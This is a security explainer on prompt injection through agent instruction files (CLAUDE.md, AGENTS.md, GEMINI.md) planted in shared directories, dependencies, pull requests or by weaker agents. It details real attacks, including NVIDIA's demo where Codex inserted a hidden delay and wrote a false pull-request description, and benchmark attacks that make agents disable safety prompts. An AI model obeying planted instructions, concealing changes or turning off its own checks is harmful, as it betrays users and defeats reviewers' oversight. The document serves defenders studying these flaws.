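You send the agent a short request and quit before running the second command. The pattern to look for is repeated attempts to find the same file name in different directories. Failed attempts matter too, because they show where someone could plant a file later. Claude Code's `/context` command doesn't show failed attempts, since it lists only loaded files. The recording covers just one session, so you'll also need to add any subdirectories where the agent could load files on demand.

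**2. List who can put a file in each directory.** On Linux, `namei -l /work/shop/api` shows the owner and basic permissions of every directory on that path. Add the people whose files arrive through Git, a package manager or a downloaded archive, and any other agents or programs that write to the project.

**3. Compare each writer with the agent.** You have found the flaw if the agent can do something the writer can't and you didn't mean to take instructions from that writer.

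Suppose Ana starts Claude Code in `/work/shop/api` on a shared server where every user can create files in `/work`. The agent can read her private keys and publish changes to the shop's code.

| Directory | Who can supply a file | What the agent can do that they can't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/` | Administrators | Nothing | No problem |
| `/work` | Every user of the server | Read Ana's keys and publish the shop's code | Problem |
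| `/work/shop` and `/work/shop/api` | The shop's developers | Read Ana's keys | Acceptable if she trusts the team this far |
| `/work/shop/api/vendor/lib` | The library's authors | Read Ana's keys and publish the shop's code | Problem, though a smaller one if she already runs the library under her account |

If Ana uses Codex instead, only the third row remains. With Claude Code, she can fix a problem row by excluding the directory from the search, removing the writer's access or reducing the agent's permissions.

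The test covers only instruction files, but outside text can reach the model in other ways. The version of Claude Code that Li and colleagues examined also put the five most recent commit messages in the system role at launch. Someone whose commit Ana had downloaded could therefore get instructions to her agent without planting a file.

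## Files planted in a shared parent directory

Ana starts Claude Code in `/tmp/demo`, a directory that only she can change. The upward walk also reaches `/tmp`, where every user can create files. If another user, Max, has put a CLAUDE.md there, Ana's agent receives his text along with her own instructions. Max can't edit anything in `demo`, read Ana's private keys or run commands under her account, but her agent can, and his file might get it to do so.

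The same thing can happen in a shared folder on a company server or in the workspace of a build machine that compiles and tests code for many projects.

### What the sticky bit does

On Linux and macOS, every directory has an owner and a set of permissions. A simplified listing of three directories might look like this:

```
drwxrwxrwt   root   root   /tmp
drwxrwxr-x   root   devs   /work
drwxr-xr-x   ana    ana    /home/ana
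```

The `d` stands for directory. The next nine characters show permissions, three each for the owner, a named group of users and everyone else. A `w` means those users can create files in the directory. Everyone can create files in `/tmp`, members of `devs` can in `/work`, and only Ana can in her home directory. The administrator account, `root`, can also write to all three.

The `t` at the end of the first line is the sticky bit. Anyone who can write to a directory can normally delete or rename other people's files there, because those actions change the directory that lists the files. This would cause constant trouble in `/tmp`, where many users' programs keep temporary files. With the sticky bit set, only the file's owner, the directory's owner or an administrator can delete or rename a file. Anyone can still create a file under an unused name.

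The sticky bit therefore doesn't stop Max from planting a file, and it prevents Ana from deleting the file afterward. She has to ask an administrator or move her project. She could create her own `/tmp/CLAUDE.md` first, which Max couldn't replace, but he could still plant `CLAUDE.local.md` or `.claude/CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code also accepts in the same directory.

In a shared directory without the sticky bit, such as `/work` above, any member of `devs` could also delete a colleague's CLAUDE.md and put a different one in its place.

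### The Claw Code finding

Claw Code is an open-source coding agent written in Rust, and its original GitHub repository is `ultraworkers/claw-code`. Its tagline refers to "leaked Claude Code", but according to the README of Claw Code (2026), Anthropic neither maintains nor endorses the project. A flaw in Claw Code is therefore not necessarily a flaw in Claude Code, even though both look for files called CLAUDE.md.

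Claw Code's *ROADMAP #88* (2026) describes a test on 17 April 2026. The tester put a CLAUDE.md in a folder under `/tmp`, created a new Git repository two levels below it, and ran a command there that prints the agent's system prompt. The prompt contained the full text of the planted file. The search function continued upward until there was no parent directory left. It didn't check for a Git repository, so the new one didn't stop the search. A CLAUDE.md directly in `/tmp` would have reached every session started below `/tmp`.

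The test shows that the text was in the system prompt before the user typed anything, but not that a model would have obeyed it. Claw Code searched for skills in the same unbounded way, but the roadmap entry rates the CLAUDE.md problem as worse because a planted skill has no effect until the agent uses it. Claw Code's diagnostic command showed how many instruction files had loaded, but not where they were.

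A day later, the project recorded a related error in its settings search. Claw Code looked for instruction files in every parent directory but looked for project settings only in the working directory. If a settings file at the project root limited the agent to read-only access, a session started in a subdirectory ignored that limit and ran with full access. The agent could therefore load a stranger's instructions from `/tmp` and miss the setting that would have kept it from carrying them out.

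Kim (2026), in *docs(roadmap): add #439*, reported a second test on 11 May, using three nested directories that each contained a CLAUDE.md. A session started below them loaded all three files, and a Git root still didn't stop the search. Kim also concluded that the search stops at the user's home directory, but the test doesn't support this. It ran under `/tmp`, which isn't inside the home directory, so even an unlimited upward search would not have reached the home directory.

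The fix landed on 4 June, seven weeks after the first report. According to the accompanying README (Claw Code, 2026), the search now ends at the Git root, or covers only the working directory if there is no repository. This is stricter than the original proposal, under which the search would have continued to the home directory if it found no project root. The status command now shows each file's path and whether the file is outside the project.

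Claude Code's documentation still described no such limit in November 2026, and Anthropic mentioned no check of who owns the files. Max's CLAUDE.md should therefore load in Ana's session, though as a user message rather than in the system prompt.

Anthropic treats imports more cautiously. Importing a file from outside the working directory triggers an approval prompt, which Anthropic says protects users from files that other people commit to a shared project. A CLAUDE.md in `/tmp` is also outside Ana's working directory and may also come from someone else, but Anthropic describes no similar prompt for it.

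### Tool servers from a parent directory

A planted CLAUDE.md works only if the model follows it. A harness may also search parent directories for settings that start programs, and a planted settings file could then run an attacker's program regardless of what the model does.

Claude Code reads such settings from `.mcp.json`. The file lists servers that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. A server can be a program that Claude Code starts on the user's computer.

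Felix Billières, a security tester who uses the alias Belt, extracted the code that version 2.1.63 uses to find these files. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude* dates that version to 28 February 2026. Billières found that the code searched the working directory and every directory above it except the filesystem root. It didn't check who owned a file or whether everyone could write to the directory. If two files defined a server with the same name, the one closer to the working directory took precedence, so a file in `/tmp` could add a server but not replace one from the project.

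Billières then put a `.mcp.json` in `/tmp`, created a Git repository in a folder below it and started Claude Code there. Claude Code asked whether to use the server defined in that file. The prompt gave the server's name but not the file's location, so it looked the same as a prompt for one of the project's own servers. Once the user approved it, the server ran under the user's account and could open the file containing their Claude credentials.

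He decided not to report this to Anthropic as a vulnerability, mainly because the user still has to approve the server. He expected Anthropic to reply that the prompt was working as intended. He also conceded that few people develop software in `/tmp`, that many tools search parent directories, and that Anthropic's reporting rules exclude some attacks that depend on a particular environment.

The approval prompt protects users who read it and recognise that something is wrong. But the attacker chooses the server's name and can copy the name of a well-known development tool. Users who have previously chosen to approve all future project servers get no prompt. Billières adds that Claude Code also skips the prompt when it runs without a terminal session, as it often does on build machines.

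Removing the server is harder than adding it. The `claude mcp remove` command looks only in the working directory, so Billières says the user has to find and delete the file by hand. If another user created the file in `/tmp`, the sticky bit prevents the user from deleting it.

It is unclear whether later versions search differently. Two unofficial sites disagree: Claude World, a community site, describes a search through all parent directories that ignores Git repositories, while Claude Code Internals says that the search goes up to the home directory. Even if the second description is right, it leaves open what happens to a project in `/tmp`, because a search going up from there never reaches the home directory. Ana can check her own version with the `strace` test described earlier, by searching the recording for `.mcp.json` instead of AGENTS.

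Anthropic has changed at least one case of automatic approval. According to *Compare Versions*, a copy of Claude Code's changelog, Claude Code used to approve and connect to servers automatically when Claude Code's output went to another program, but a later version shows them as pending approval. This change doesn't limit where Claude Code searches.

### Who can create the project marker

Codex stops at the project root, which excludes most files in shared parent directories. But it identifies the root by an entry named `.git`, and someone who can create an AGENTS.md in a directory can usually create a `.git` there too.

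Suppose `/tmp/demo` is a plain folder with no `.git`. The search rule that OpenAI documents then leads to the following result:

1. At first, Codex finds no `.git` in `demo` or above it, so it reads instructions only from `demo`.
2. Max creates `/tmp/.git` and `/tmp/AGENTS.md`. The `.git` can be empty.
3. The next time Ana starts Codex in `demo`, it finds Max's `.git` and treats `/tmp` as the project root.
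4. Codex reads the instruction files from the root down to the working directory, beginning with Max's.

This is a derivation from the documented rule, not the result of a test. Codex may contain a check that OpenAI hasn't documented.

If Ana runs `git init` in `demo`, Codex finds her `.git` first and never reaches `/tmp`. The attack therefore works only on folders outside a repository, such as quick experiments and unpacked archives, which people tend to keep in `/tmp`.

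Changing the marker can remove this protection. OpenAI's example adds `.hg` and `.sl`, which belong to other version-control systems, and keeps `.git`, so the search still ends at Ana's own repository. But if her company replaces `.git` with a marker such as `.company-root`, the search no longer ends at a repository that lacks the new marker. Max could then put a `.company-root` in `/tmp`, and his planted instructions would also apply to Ana's repositories there that lack the marker. If the list of markers is empty, Max has no marker to plant.

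A higher project root also affects settings, because Codex looks for `.codex/config.toml` in each directory from the root down and would now check `/tmp` too. It ignores these files unless the user has trusted the project.

LangChain's Deep Agents Code has a similar rule. It looks for `.mcp.json` in the nearest parent directory with a `.git` folder, or in the working directory if there is none, so a planted `.git` could make it load tool servers from `/tmp`. According to Docs.rs' *opi-coding-agent 0.4.0*, opi-coding-agent also stops at the Git root, but without a repository it continues to the top of the filesystem. Max wouldn't need to plant a `.git` for that agent.

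The table shows whether each agent loads Max's instruction file from `/tmp` when Ana starts the agent in `/tmp/demo`, assuming the file has a name the agent accepts.

| Agent | No `.git` in `demo` or above | Max has created `/tmp/.git` | Ana has a `.git` in `demo` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Codex | No | Yes (derived, not tested) | No |
| opi-coding-agent | Yes | Yes | No |

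### Shared machines and personal laptops

The risk is small on a laptop that only Ana uses, because no one else has an account they could use to plant a file, even in `/tmp`.

A program could still leave one there by accident. Claw Code's roadmap gives the examples of a build and an installer script that drop a CLAUDE.md in `/tmp`. A malicious program with fewer permissions than Ana could also put one there on purpose, since even a restricted program can often write to `/tmp`. For instance, an example configuration from OpenAI lets a sandboxed Codex write there.

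University servers are riskier, since hundreds of people who don't know each other may share one `/tmp`. Projects in home directories are normally safe there too, but people sometimes move their work to a shared disk, perhaps because their home directories are too small for the data. If each user has a private directory on that disk but everyone can write to its parent directory, any user can plant a file there for all the others.

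File permissions may offer no protection on a build machine, where jobs for different projects often run under the same account and in neighbouring directories. One job could leave a CLAUDE.md in their parent directory, and an agent in a later job would load it. The attacker wouldn't need an account on the machine, only a way to get a job to run, such as a pull request that the machine builds automatically. Billières mentions build machines as a likely target, but he didn't test one. The risk largely disappears if the build service creates a new machine for every job and deletes it afterwards.

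Shared Windows computers may have a similar problem. The Git flaw from MITRE's catalogue used the top of the C: drive, which is above every project on the drive, and Claude Code accepts a CLAUDE.md inside a `.claude` folder. Anyone who can create a folder there could therefore probably plant instructions for all of those projects, though this too is inferred rather than tested.

### Useful and forgotten parent files

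Some developers rely on files above the project root. For example, Ana might keep three repositories in `/home/ana/work` and put one CLAUDE.md there with her rules for commit messages. Claude Code then loads that file in all three. This extends the arrangement Anthropic describes for large repositories, where a top-level file contains the general rules and each subdirectory adds its own.

A search that ends at the Git root wouldn't find Ana's shared file in `work`. The April proposal for Claw Code included a setting to allow parent files, which the program would have labelled as coming from a parent directory. The June README doesn't mention such a setting. Ana's file is safe as long as only she can write to `work`. If she moved it and the repositories to `/work` on a server, every member of `devs` could change her agent's instructions.

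A file in a parent directory can also cause trouble when no attacker planted it. Kim found that a CLAUDE.md left in `/tmp` after an earlier test loaded in unrelated projects. The home directory is another likely place for a forgotten file. If Ana once started Claude Code there and ran `/init`, she may have a `/home/ana/CLAUDE.md` that loads in every project under that directory. This file is separate from her personal file, `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`.

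Even if the forgotten file contains nothing worse than an outdated test command, by default it stops Claude Code from reading AGENTS.md in all of those projects. According to Anthropic, a CLAUDE.md somewhere on the project's path is the usual reason an AGENTS.md doesn't load. Ana's agent could therefore miss her team's rules because of a file she wrote months ago. She can find the file with `/context all`.

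## Files in dependencies, nested folders and pull requests

To plant a file in `/tmp`, Max needs an account or a program on Ana's computer. An attacker can get a file below her working directory without either, because Ana and her tools routinely copy other people's files there. For example, a library's author can add a CLAUDE.md to the library and wait for Ana to download the next version.

### How other people's files get into a project

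Vendored code, like the `vendor` directory in `shop`, is another project's source code that a team has copied into its own repository. An installed package comes from a public registry through a package manager such as npm. A submodule is a Git repository inside another one. The outer repository records only the submodule's address and the commit to use, and Git downloads everything in that commit, including any instruction files.

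Files also arrive when Ana or her agent unpacks an archive or when she checks out a pull request, which replaces her copy of the project with the contributor's version.

| How the files arrive | Where they end up | What a reviewer sees in Git |
|---|---|---|
| Vendored code | `vendor/` or a similar directory | Every new file, often among hundreds of others |
| Installed package | Often `node_modules/` or `.venv/` in the project | Nothing, because Git normally ignores these directories |
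| Submodule | The submodule's own directory | One changed commit identifier |
| Unpacked archive | Wherever the user or the agent unpacks it | Nothing, unless someone commits the files |
| Pull request | Anywhere in the project, including the top directory | Every changed file |

Some package managers keep libraries outside the project, as Go normally does by storing them in a shared cache in the user's home directory. Package authors also choose which files to publish, and many leave out files meant only for the library's own developers. A library with a CLAUDE.md in its repository may therefore have none in its package, but an attacker can make sure the package includes one.

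Most instruction files that arrive this way are probably harmless. In the October 2026 census, more than a quarter of popular repositories had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md, and anyone who adds such a repository as a submodule gets the file too. But the file is meant for people working on the library. If it includes an instruction to record every change in the library's changelog, Ana's agent may start editing a changelog that has nothing to do with her task.

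An agent can find these files by searching subfolders at launch or by loading them on demand. Even if it does neither, code from a dependency can write a new instruction file in a directory that the agent searches.

### A downward search at launch

Li and colleagues describe an attack on a maintainer who uses Gemini CLI to review pull requests. The attacker's pull request contains a GEMINI.md deep inside a directory of example build output. Gemini CLI checks out the attacker's branch, searches its subdirectories and adds the file to its context, where it can influence the review.

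This is a scenario for version 0.39.0-nightly, and the researchers report no result for the review itself. The search at launch finds the file only if the contributor's branch is already checked out when Gemini CLI starts, as it usually is in an automated review. If Ana starts the program first and then asks it to fetch the pull request, the search has already finished. The file could still load later in the session, because the tested version rereads the project's GEMINI.md files, including those in subdirectories, whenever the model saves something to memory.

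The researchers did run a complete attack with a nested GEMINI.md, but in a different situation, where a user asks Gemini CLI to explain an unfamiliar repository. In this demonstration, described earlier, the model copied the attacker's text into the user's personal file. The user in the scenario is a security expert who inspects the repository before starting the agent. He reads the top-level GEMINI.md, checks the source, script and test directories, and finds nothing suspicious. The planted file is in what looks like a build cache. A search by name, such as `find . -name GEMINI.md`, would have found it.

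The limit of 200 directories protects some large projects. Suppose a repository has 10 top-level directories with 12 inside each. The first two levels contain 10 + 120 = 130 directories, which leaves room for about 70 on the third level and none on the fourth. An attacker who contributes to a project of this size has to put the file fairly near the top, where people are more likely to notice it. The limit doesn't protect against attackers who own the repository, because they can keep the number of directories small.

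### Loading a file when the agent opens its neighbour

On-demand loading has no such limit, because the agent's work leads it to the file. Suppose Ana asks Claude Code why the shop rejects certain postcodes, without mentioning the library in `vendor/lib`. The error message points to a function in that library, so the agent opens the function's source file, and Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md in the same directory.

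Li and colleagues describe this behaviour in Claude Code 2.1.88. The component can be a library, a tool, a set of documents or an unpacked archive, and none of its code has to run. The nested file gets the same user role as a CLAUDE.md loaded at launch.

For their complete attack on Claude Code, the researchers used a skill instead of a CLAUDE.md. A user asks the agent to build a website in the style of one she likes. That site offers its source code as an archive, which the agent downloads and unpacks in `/tmp`. When the agent reads one of the pages, Claude Code finds a skill in the archive and gives the model its description. The model invokes the skill, which contains a command that Claude Code runs automatically while loading the skill's text. The user has already approved the program that the command needs, so Claude Code doesn't prompt her again, and the attacker's code runs on her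 computer.

The full text of a nested CLAUDE.md enters the context immediately, whereas the model may never choose to use a skill. But unlike a skill, a CLAUDE.md can't run a command by itself, so the command runs only if the model follows the instruction. Anthropic describes on-demand loading only for subdirectories of the working directory, so a CLAUDE.md in an archive under `/tmp` might not have loaded.

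Users can exclude particular CLAUDE.md files by path, but they have to do so before the agent opens something nearby.

### A real attack through a pull request

A contributor can also change the instruction file at the top of the project, which most agents load at launch. This is easier to notice than a change to a nested file, but in an automated review the agent may read the edited file before any person does.

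Such reviews often run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts a temporary machine, called a runner, when someone opens a pull request. According to Microsoft (2026), a workflow can give the runner GitHub access tokens, cloud credentials, keys for other online services and tokens for publishing packages.

In February 2026, someone tried to exploit such a review. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that a GitHub account of that name attacked at least seven public repositories over ten days. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude model. One target, `ambient-code/platform`, used Claude Code to review pull requests. The attacker submitted a pull request that replaced 109 lines of the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to alter the README, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request.

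The workflow made this unusually easy. It checked out the contributor's version of the project, including the new CLAUDE.md, and told Claude to read that file as the project's main instructions. Any GitHub user could trigger the review, which ran with permission to write to the repository. Sharma points out that Anthropic's official examples use none of these settings and that its security documentation warns against letting any user start the workflow.

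Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, recognised the attack and began its review with a warning. The attacker then opened a second pull request, with the instructions disguised as ordinary review guidelines. Claude refused to follow those too and advised the maintainers not to merge the change. The workflow allowed Claude to run only a few commands for reading and commenting on pull requests. If it had complied, it might have posted the false approval, but it could not have edited the README or committed anything.

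In the package experiment by Wang and colleagues, Claude Code with the same model often imported the attacker's package, so the two refusals don't show that the model is safe from planted files. The results probably differ because an unauthorised commit and a false approval look more like an attack than an unfamiliar package name does.

The same account had more success with ordinary malicious code. Sharma, whose company sells protection for build workflows, says the account got its commands to run in at least four of the seven targets. In the security scanner Trivy, it stole an access token that let it take over the repository. A planted instruction file may be less reliable than direct code execution for an attacker who can get a workflow to run code.

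### A dependency that writes its own AGENTS.md

If a library's code runs, it can create an AGENTS.md in the project's top directory, where Codex looks for one. The library can therefore influence even an agent that never loads instruction files from subdirectories.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates this with Codex running in a remote container without internet access. The researchers reported it to OpenAI on 1 July 2025 and published it on 20 April 2026. Their test project was a small Go program that printed a greeting and used a library they had written for the attack. The developer asked Codex to change the greeting's wording.

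The attack had four steps:

1. The library's code ran and checked for an environment variable that identifies a Codex container. On an ordinary computer without this variable, the library did nothing unusual.
2. Having found the variable, it created an AGENTS.md in the directory where the program was running.
3. Codex read the file and followed its instructions to ignore the developer's request and add a five-minute delay to the program instead.
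4. Codex submitted the delay as a pull request that it described as the change to the greeting.

The model did not carry out any part of the developer's request. The published version of the modified program waits five minutes and then still prints the old greeting. OpenAI's ranking of instructions places the developer's request above an AGENTS.md, but the planted file contained a claim of authority over everything else, and the model acted on it.

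To hide the change, the attackers used the planted file to tell Codex to leave the delay out of its messages and describe the pull request in terms of the original request. They also told Codex to add a comment to the program with a request that other AI systems not mention the delay. The model that wrote the summary left the delay out. The AGENTS.md was a new file that Git wasn't tracking, so it would not normally appear in the pull request.

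A reviewer who read the changed lines could still have seen both the delay and the comment, so the attack depended on the reviewer trusting the summary. That is more likely with a large change than with this small one.

NVIDIA's researchers say that the build step ran the library. But in their published code, the library writes the file only when the program calls one of its functions, and building a Go program doesn't call them. Something must have run the program, perhaps the agent while testing its work. NVIDIA doesn't fully explain when Codex read the file. According to OpenAI's current documentation, Codex collects its instruction files before it starts work, so a file that appears later should load automatically only in the next session. In the demonstration, the model may have found the file with its ordinary tools, or the 2025 version of Codex may have behaved differently.

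### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI first asked how much risk the attack added beyond that of a malicious dependency, and whether a reviewer could see the change. NVIDIA answered that an AI agent lets an attacker adapt to the victim's code and that human reviewers miss things. On 19 August 2025, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase risk beyond what compromised dependencies and existing AI services already allowed, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because the attacker must already be able to run code.

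The reply is convincing about the demonstration itself. The program calls the malicious library every time it runs, so the library could have caused the five-minute delay without Codex. The library also ran in the same container as Codex and could have edited the same source files itself.

The planted file does give the attacker a few other abilities, however:

| Aim | The library's code alone | With a planted AGENTS.md |
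|---|---|---|
| Change the project's source code | Possible, but the attacker must prepare a change that fits | The agent fits the change to the code it finds |
| Mislead the reviewer | No direct control over the pull request's description | The agent writes a false description |
| Continue after the team removes the library | Only through changes it has already made | The file can affect later sessions until someone deletes it |

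OpenAI's mention of existing AI services seems to answer the point about adapting to the victim's code, since malicious code can send that code to an outside model and ask for a suitable change. But the agent had no internet access in NVIDIA's test container. If the same restriction applied to the library, it could not have reached an outside model, but the planted file still let it use a model through the agent.

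The reply is weakest when the library has fewer permissions than the agent, for example when Ana runs the shop's tests in a container and her agent outside it. A malicious test library in the container can't read her private keys. But if the container can write to `shop`, the library can leave an AGENTS.md there, and the agent that loads it in her next session can read the keys.

Malicious code in a test library normally stays on the developers' machines, because the shop doesn't deliver its test tools to customers. But if a planted file in the library makes the agent change the shop's own source code, that change can reach customers.

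OpenAI's argument also doesn't cover nested GEMINI.md and CLAUDE.md files, which can load before any of the third party's code has run.

### Evidence on how often this happens

No study has yet counted planted instruction files in dependencies or pull requests. Several large studies from 2026 measure something close, and readers could easily mistake their figures for such counts.

#### Poisoned repositories

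*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automatically hides malicious code in a repository. The program runs a coding agent on a clean copy of the project to find out which code a normal task executes. A second agent, acting as a security reviewer, ranks those places by how suspicious they look, and the program puts the malicious code in the least suspicious ones. It then tests up to four disguises per round for up to three rounds, using the reasons for each failure to improve the next attempt.

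The researchers tried to steal data, destroy files, replace security settings or install a backdoor in 136 open-source projects. They succeeded in 384 of 536 attempts (71.6%) and used those 384 repositories as a benchmark for testing other agents. The success rate against Claude Code with Opus 4.8 was 64.7%. Each attempt could include a dozen disguises, so these figures measure how often a persistent attacker can succeed, not the chance that one poisoned repository works.

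None of these results covers instruction files. The program's six kinds of location, such as function definitions, import statements and build hooks, are all places where code runs. The nearest equivalents to instruction files are the documents used in some of the disguises. One disguise places a false audit log beside the malicious code to make it look already reviewed. Another uses invented logs and records, written as orders, to persuade the agent to run certain commands. The agent would have to open these documents itself, as it would a README, and the paper gives no separate success rate for them.

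The results support part of OpenAI's reply, because they show that an attacker who can supply code often doesn't need a planted instruction file. When Yang and colleagues ran the same poisoned repositories with other agents, switching the model changed the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, and switching the harness changed it by at most 9.1. The harness would probably matter more for an attack that uses a planted instruction file, because it determines whether the file loads at all.

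*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) tests how a repository's layout affects prompt injection, including how deeply the attacker nests the malicious text. The researchers put that text in a README.md and use an AGENTS.md only to test whether security warnings there change the result, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents obey a nested instruction file.

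#### Hidden text on GitHub

The largest study of real attacks is *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* by Nakibly and Babo (2026). They searched GitHub for text that agents receive but people don't see on the page, mostly in HTML comments, which GitHub leaves out when it displays a document.

The main sample has 142.7 million items. About 95 million are the titles and descriptions of every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026. The rest come from a public archive and include comments and reviews, some from as early as August 2025. The study also covers the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories.

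About 4.9 million items in the main sample contained hidden text. Two language models picked out the text that seemed to address an AI system. The researchers then removed text that GitHub had copied from a project's own templates and checked the remaining 5,251 items by hand. This left 2,281 findings:

| Purpose of the hidden text | Issues, pull requests and comments | Repositories with such text in the README |
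|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 0 |
| Influencing what an agent writes | 374 | 80 |
| Defending against or restricting agents | 345 | 23 |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 4 |

Defensive uses outnumbered attacks by eight to one in the main sample. Many of the defensive texts tell a contributor's agent not to fill in a part of the form that the project reserves for people. Three projects wrote more than two thirds of the defensive texts found from June to September, so the total reflects a few projects' policies more than a general habit. About one in 3.3 million items was an attack, and a single account wrote 11 of the 43 attacks.

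None of this text was in files that agents load by themselves. Nakibly and Babo state that agent instruction files are outside their study. An agent reads an issue because a workflow or a user gives it one, and it normally opens a README with a tool. The study covers the descriptions of pull requests but not the files they change. It would have missed the attack on `ambient-code/platform`, where the malicious text was plainly visible in CLAUDE.md. The ratio of 43 to 345 therefore does not measure how many instruction files are malicious.

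The study is still useful evidence about attackers. More than half of the attacks (24) targeted an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorts new issues. In nine, the attackers named that agent's actual tools or output fields, so they had probably read the project's workflow first. An attacker who does that could also find out which instruction files the agent loads.

Nakibly and Babo also tested the 43 attacks on five models with simulated tools. Only the smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out any of them, and it carried out eight. Each model had one chance to respond. The text arrived as part of an issue, and it might have had more effect in an AGENTS.md file.

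#### Risky settings

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined agent configuration in 3,171 public repositories. Of these, 2,660 were complete setups and the rest were collections of skills. In 260 of the setups (9.8%), the configuration named a package that provides tools to the agent but didn't specify its version. The package's publisher can then change what runs on a developer's computer without changing the repository. In 67 setups (2.5%), the settings let the agent run a broad range of commands without asking, which removes a check that might otherwise stop a planted instruction.

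These figures describe what the repositories contain, not what happened when someone used them. Kapner and colleagues also left out 1,633 repositories that had instruction files but no other agent configuration. A count of planted instruction files would need to include those repositories, published packages, and the files that contributors change in pull requests.

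## Files written by a less privileged agent

Suppose Ana's team runs two agents on the shop's repository. One reads each public issue and suggests a category. The other acts on the suggestion and has a token that lets it change the repository. The team expects strangers to try to manipulate the first agent, so they give it almost no permissions. But both agents work in the same copy of the project. If a stranger's issue gets the first agent to write an AGENTS.md there, the second agent may load the stranger's text as instructions.

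One of the team's own agents creates the file in a directory that the team controls, so nobody has to download it first, as they would a library.

### Why teams give agents different permissions

An agent that reads text from strangers is the most likely to encounter a prompt injection. A team can limit the damage by denying that agent passwords and write access and leaving sensitive steps to another agent or an ordinary program.

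On GitHub Actions, the team has to set up this separation itself. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an action runs in the same trust domain by default, so a manipulated agent can interfere with tool servers, read login secrets and contact any computer on the internet. Agentic Workflows, GitHub's product for running agents, divides the work into stages. According to GitHub, a compromised component can then affect only its own stage and the artifacts it passes to the next one.

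An artifact is anything one stage leaves for another, such as a report or a modified copy of the project. An attacker can do little if the first stage can pass on only a category from a fixed list. If that stage passes on a whole directory, the attacker can include any file that the next harness looks for.

### From a written file to a privileged command

The attack has four steps:

1. **Writing.** The weaker agent reads the attacker's text and creates or edits an instruction file in a directory it can write to.
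2. **Discovery.** The stronger agent starts in that directory or below it, or opens a file nearby, and its harness finds the instruction file by name.
3. **Change of role.** The harness sends the text to the model in the user or system role, although it had no authority when the weaker agent read it.
4. **Action.** The model follows the text, and the harness runs the resulting commands with the stronger agent's permissions.

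For Ana's team, the change looks like this:

```
public issue     no authority     agent can write to the project directory
AGENTS.md        user role        agent can also change the repository on GitHub
```

The first three steps use only normal features, since coding agents are supposed to edit project files and harnesses are supposed to load instruction files. Checking who owns the file doesn't help if both agents run under the same account. Checking the weaker agent's answer doesn't help either, because the agent can choose the correct category and still plant the file.

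The first and last steps depend on a model doing what the attacker wants. The best evidence for the first comes from tests of malicious issues. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) turned six issues from two open-source Python projects, SymPy and requests, into 696 malicious variants. In 4,176 runs with three coding agents, 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every safeguard. The models stopped all the blocked attacks without help from any defence in the harness.

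One type of attack in the benchmark tells the agent to change its own configuration files so that safety prompts no longer appear. It succeeded in 84.7% of cases, compared with 59.8% for creating hidden scripts and 24.9% for starting thousands of processes. The attacks had the same success rate, 72.2%, in issue text, comments, PDFs, websites and source code comments. Only attacks in image descriptions did much worse, at 16.7%.

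These rates are much higher than those of Gadgil and colleagues, whose simple attempts to get web content into an agent's instruction files failed. The task may explain the difference. A user who asks an agent to fix an issue has told it to act on the issue's text, so a malicious step can look like part of the job. The 84.7% figure measures changes to agent configuration files in general, not only AGENTS.md, and does not measure what a second agent did after loading them.

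### The finding in OpenAI's repository

Elad Meged of Novee Security found all four steps in a workflow that OpenAI used for Codex's repository, and presented the details at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The workflow ran Codex twice on each new issue to look for duplicates. Anyone with a GitHub account could supply text for the first pass by opening an issue.

The two passes shared a working directory. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that an attacker could use the first pass to write malicious instructions to AGENTS.md, which the second pass then loaded as trusted. Between the passes, a fixed program checked the first one's answer but not what else had changed in the directory, so the attack could succeed even when the answer was harmless.

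The first pass needed only permission to write to the project directory. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the documentation for the component that runs Codex in such workflows, lists this as the default. In this mode, OpenAI keeps `.git` and `.agents` read-only, but that protection doesn't cover an AGENTS.md at the top of the project.

It is less clear how much power the attacker gained. Witts describes the second pass as more privileged, but in a copy of the workflow file, OpenAI's *Issue Deduplicator*, the job that searches for duplicates has permission only to read the repository's contents. (A job is a series of steps that run on one machine.) If both passes ran in that job, they had the same permissions on GitHub. The attacker would still have gained a higher role for the planted text and a way around the check, but no new access to the repository. Meged may have attacked a different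 version of the file.

#### OpenAI's response

Witts reports that OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, adds that the company documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input and that the researchers warned other organisations with similar workflows that they might still be vulnerable.

The repository's history also shows that OpenAI (2026) had split the work into two jobs by 3 March. The stated purpose was to search all issues first and then, if that found nothing, only the open ones. The split may therefore be separate from the response to Novee, though it could also have removed the shared directory.

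OpenAI's *Security*, a guide for people who run Codex on GitHub, now says to treat `AGENTS.md`, `AGENTS.override.md` and any other configured instruction files as untrusted when Codex works on content from a pull request. This wording covers a file that a contributor submitted, but it doesn't clearly cover Novee's case, where the attacker submitted only an issue and Codex wrote the file.

OpenAI also warns in the guide that Codex could leave changes for a more privileged process later in the same job, and recommends running Codex as the job's last step. Its example is a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically. An AGENTS.md file can do similar damage if the later process is another agent.

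The example workflow in OpenAI's documentation avoids the problem. Codex reviews a pull request in a job that can only read the repository, and a second job posts the review as a comment. The second job runs an ordinary script instead of a model. Only the text of the review passes between the jobs, so an AGENTS.md left on the first job's machine doesn't reach the second.

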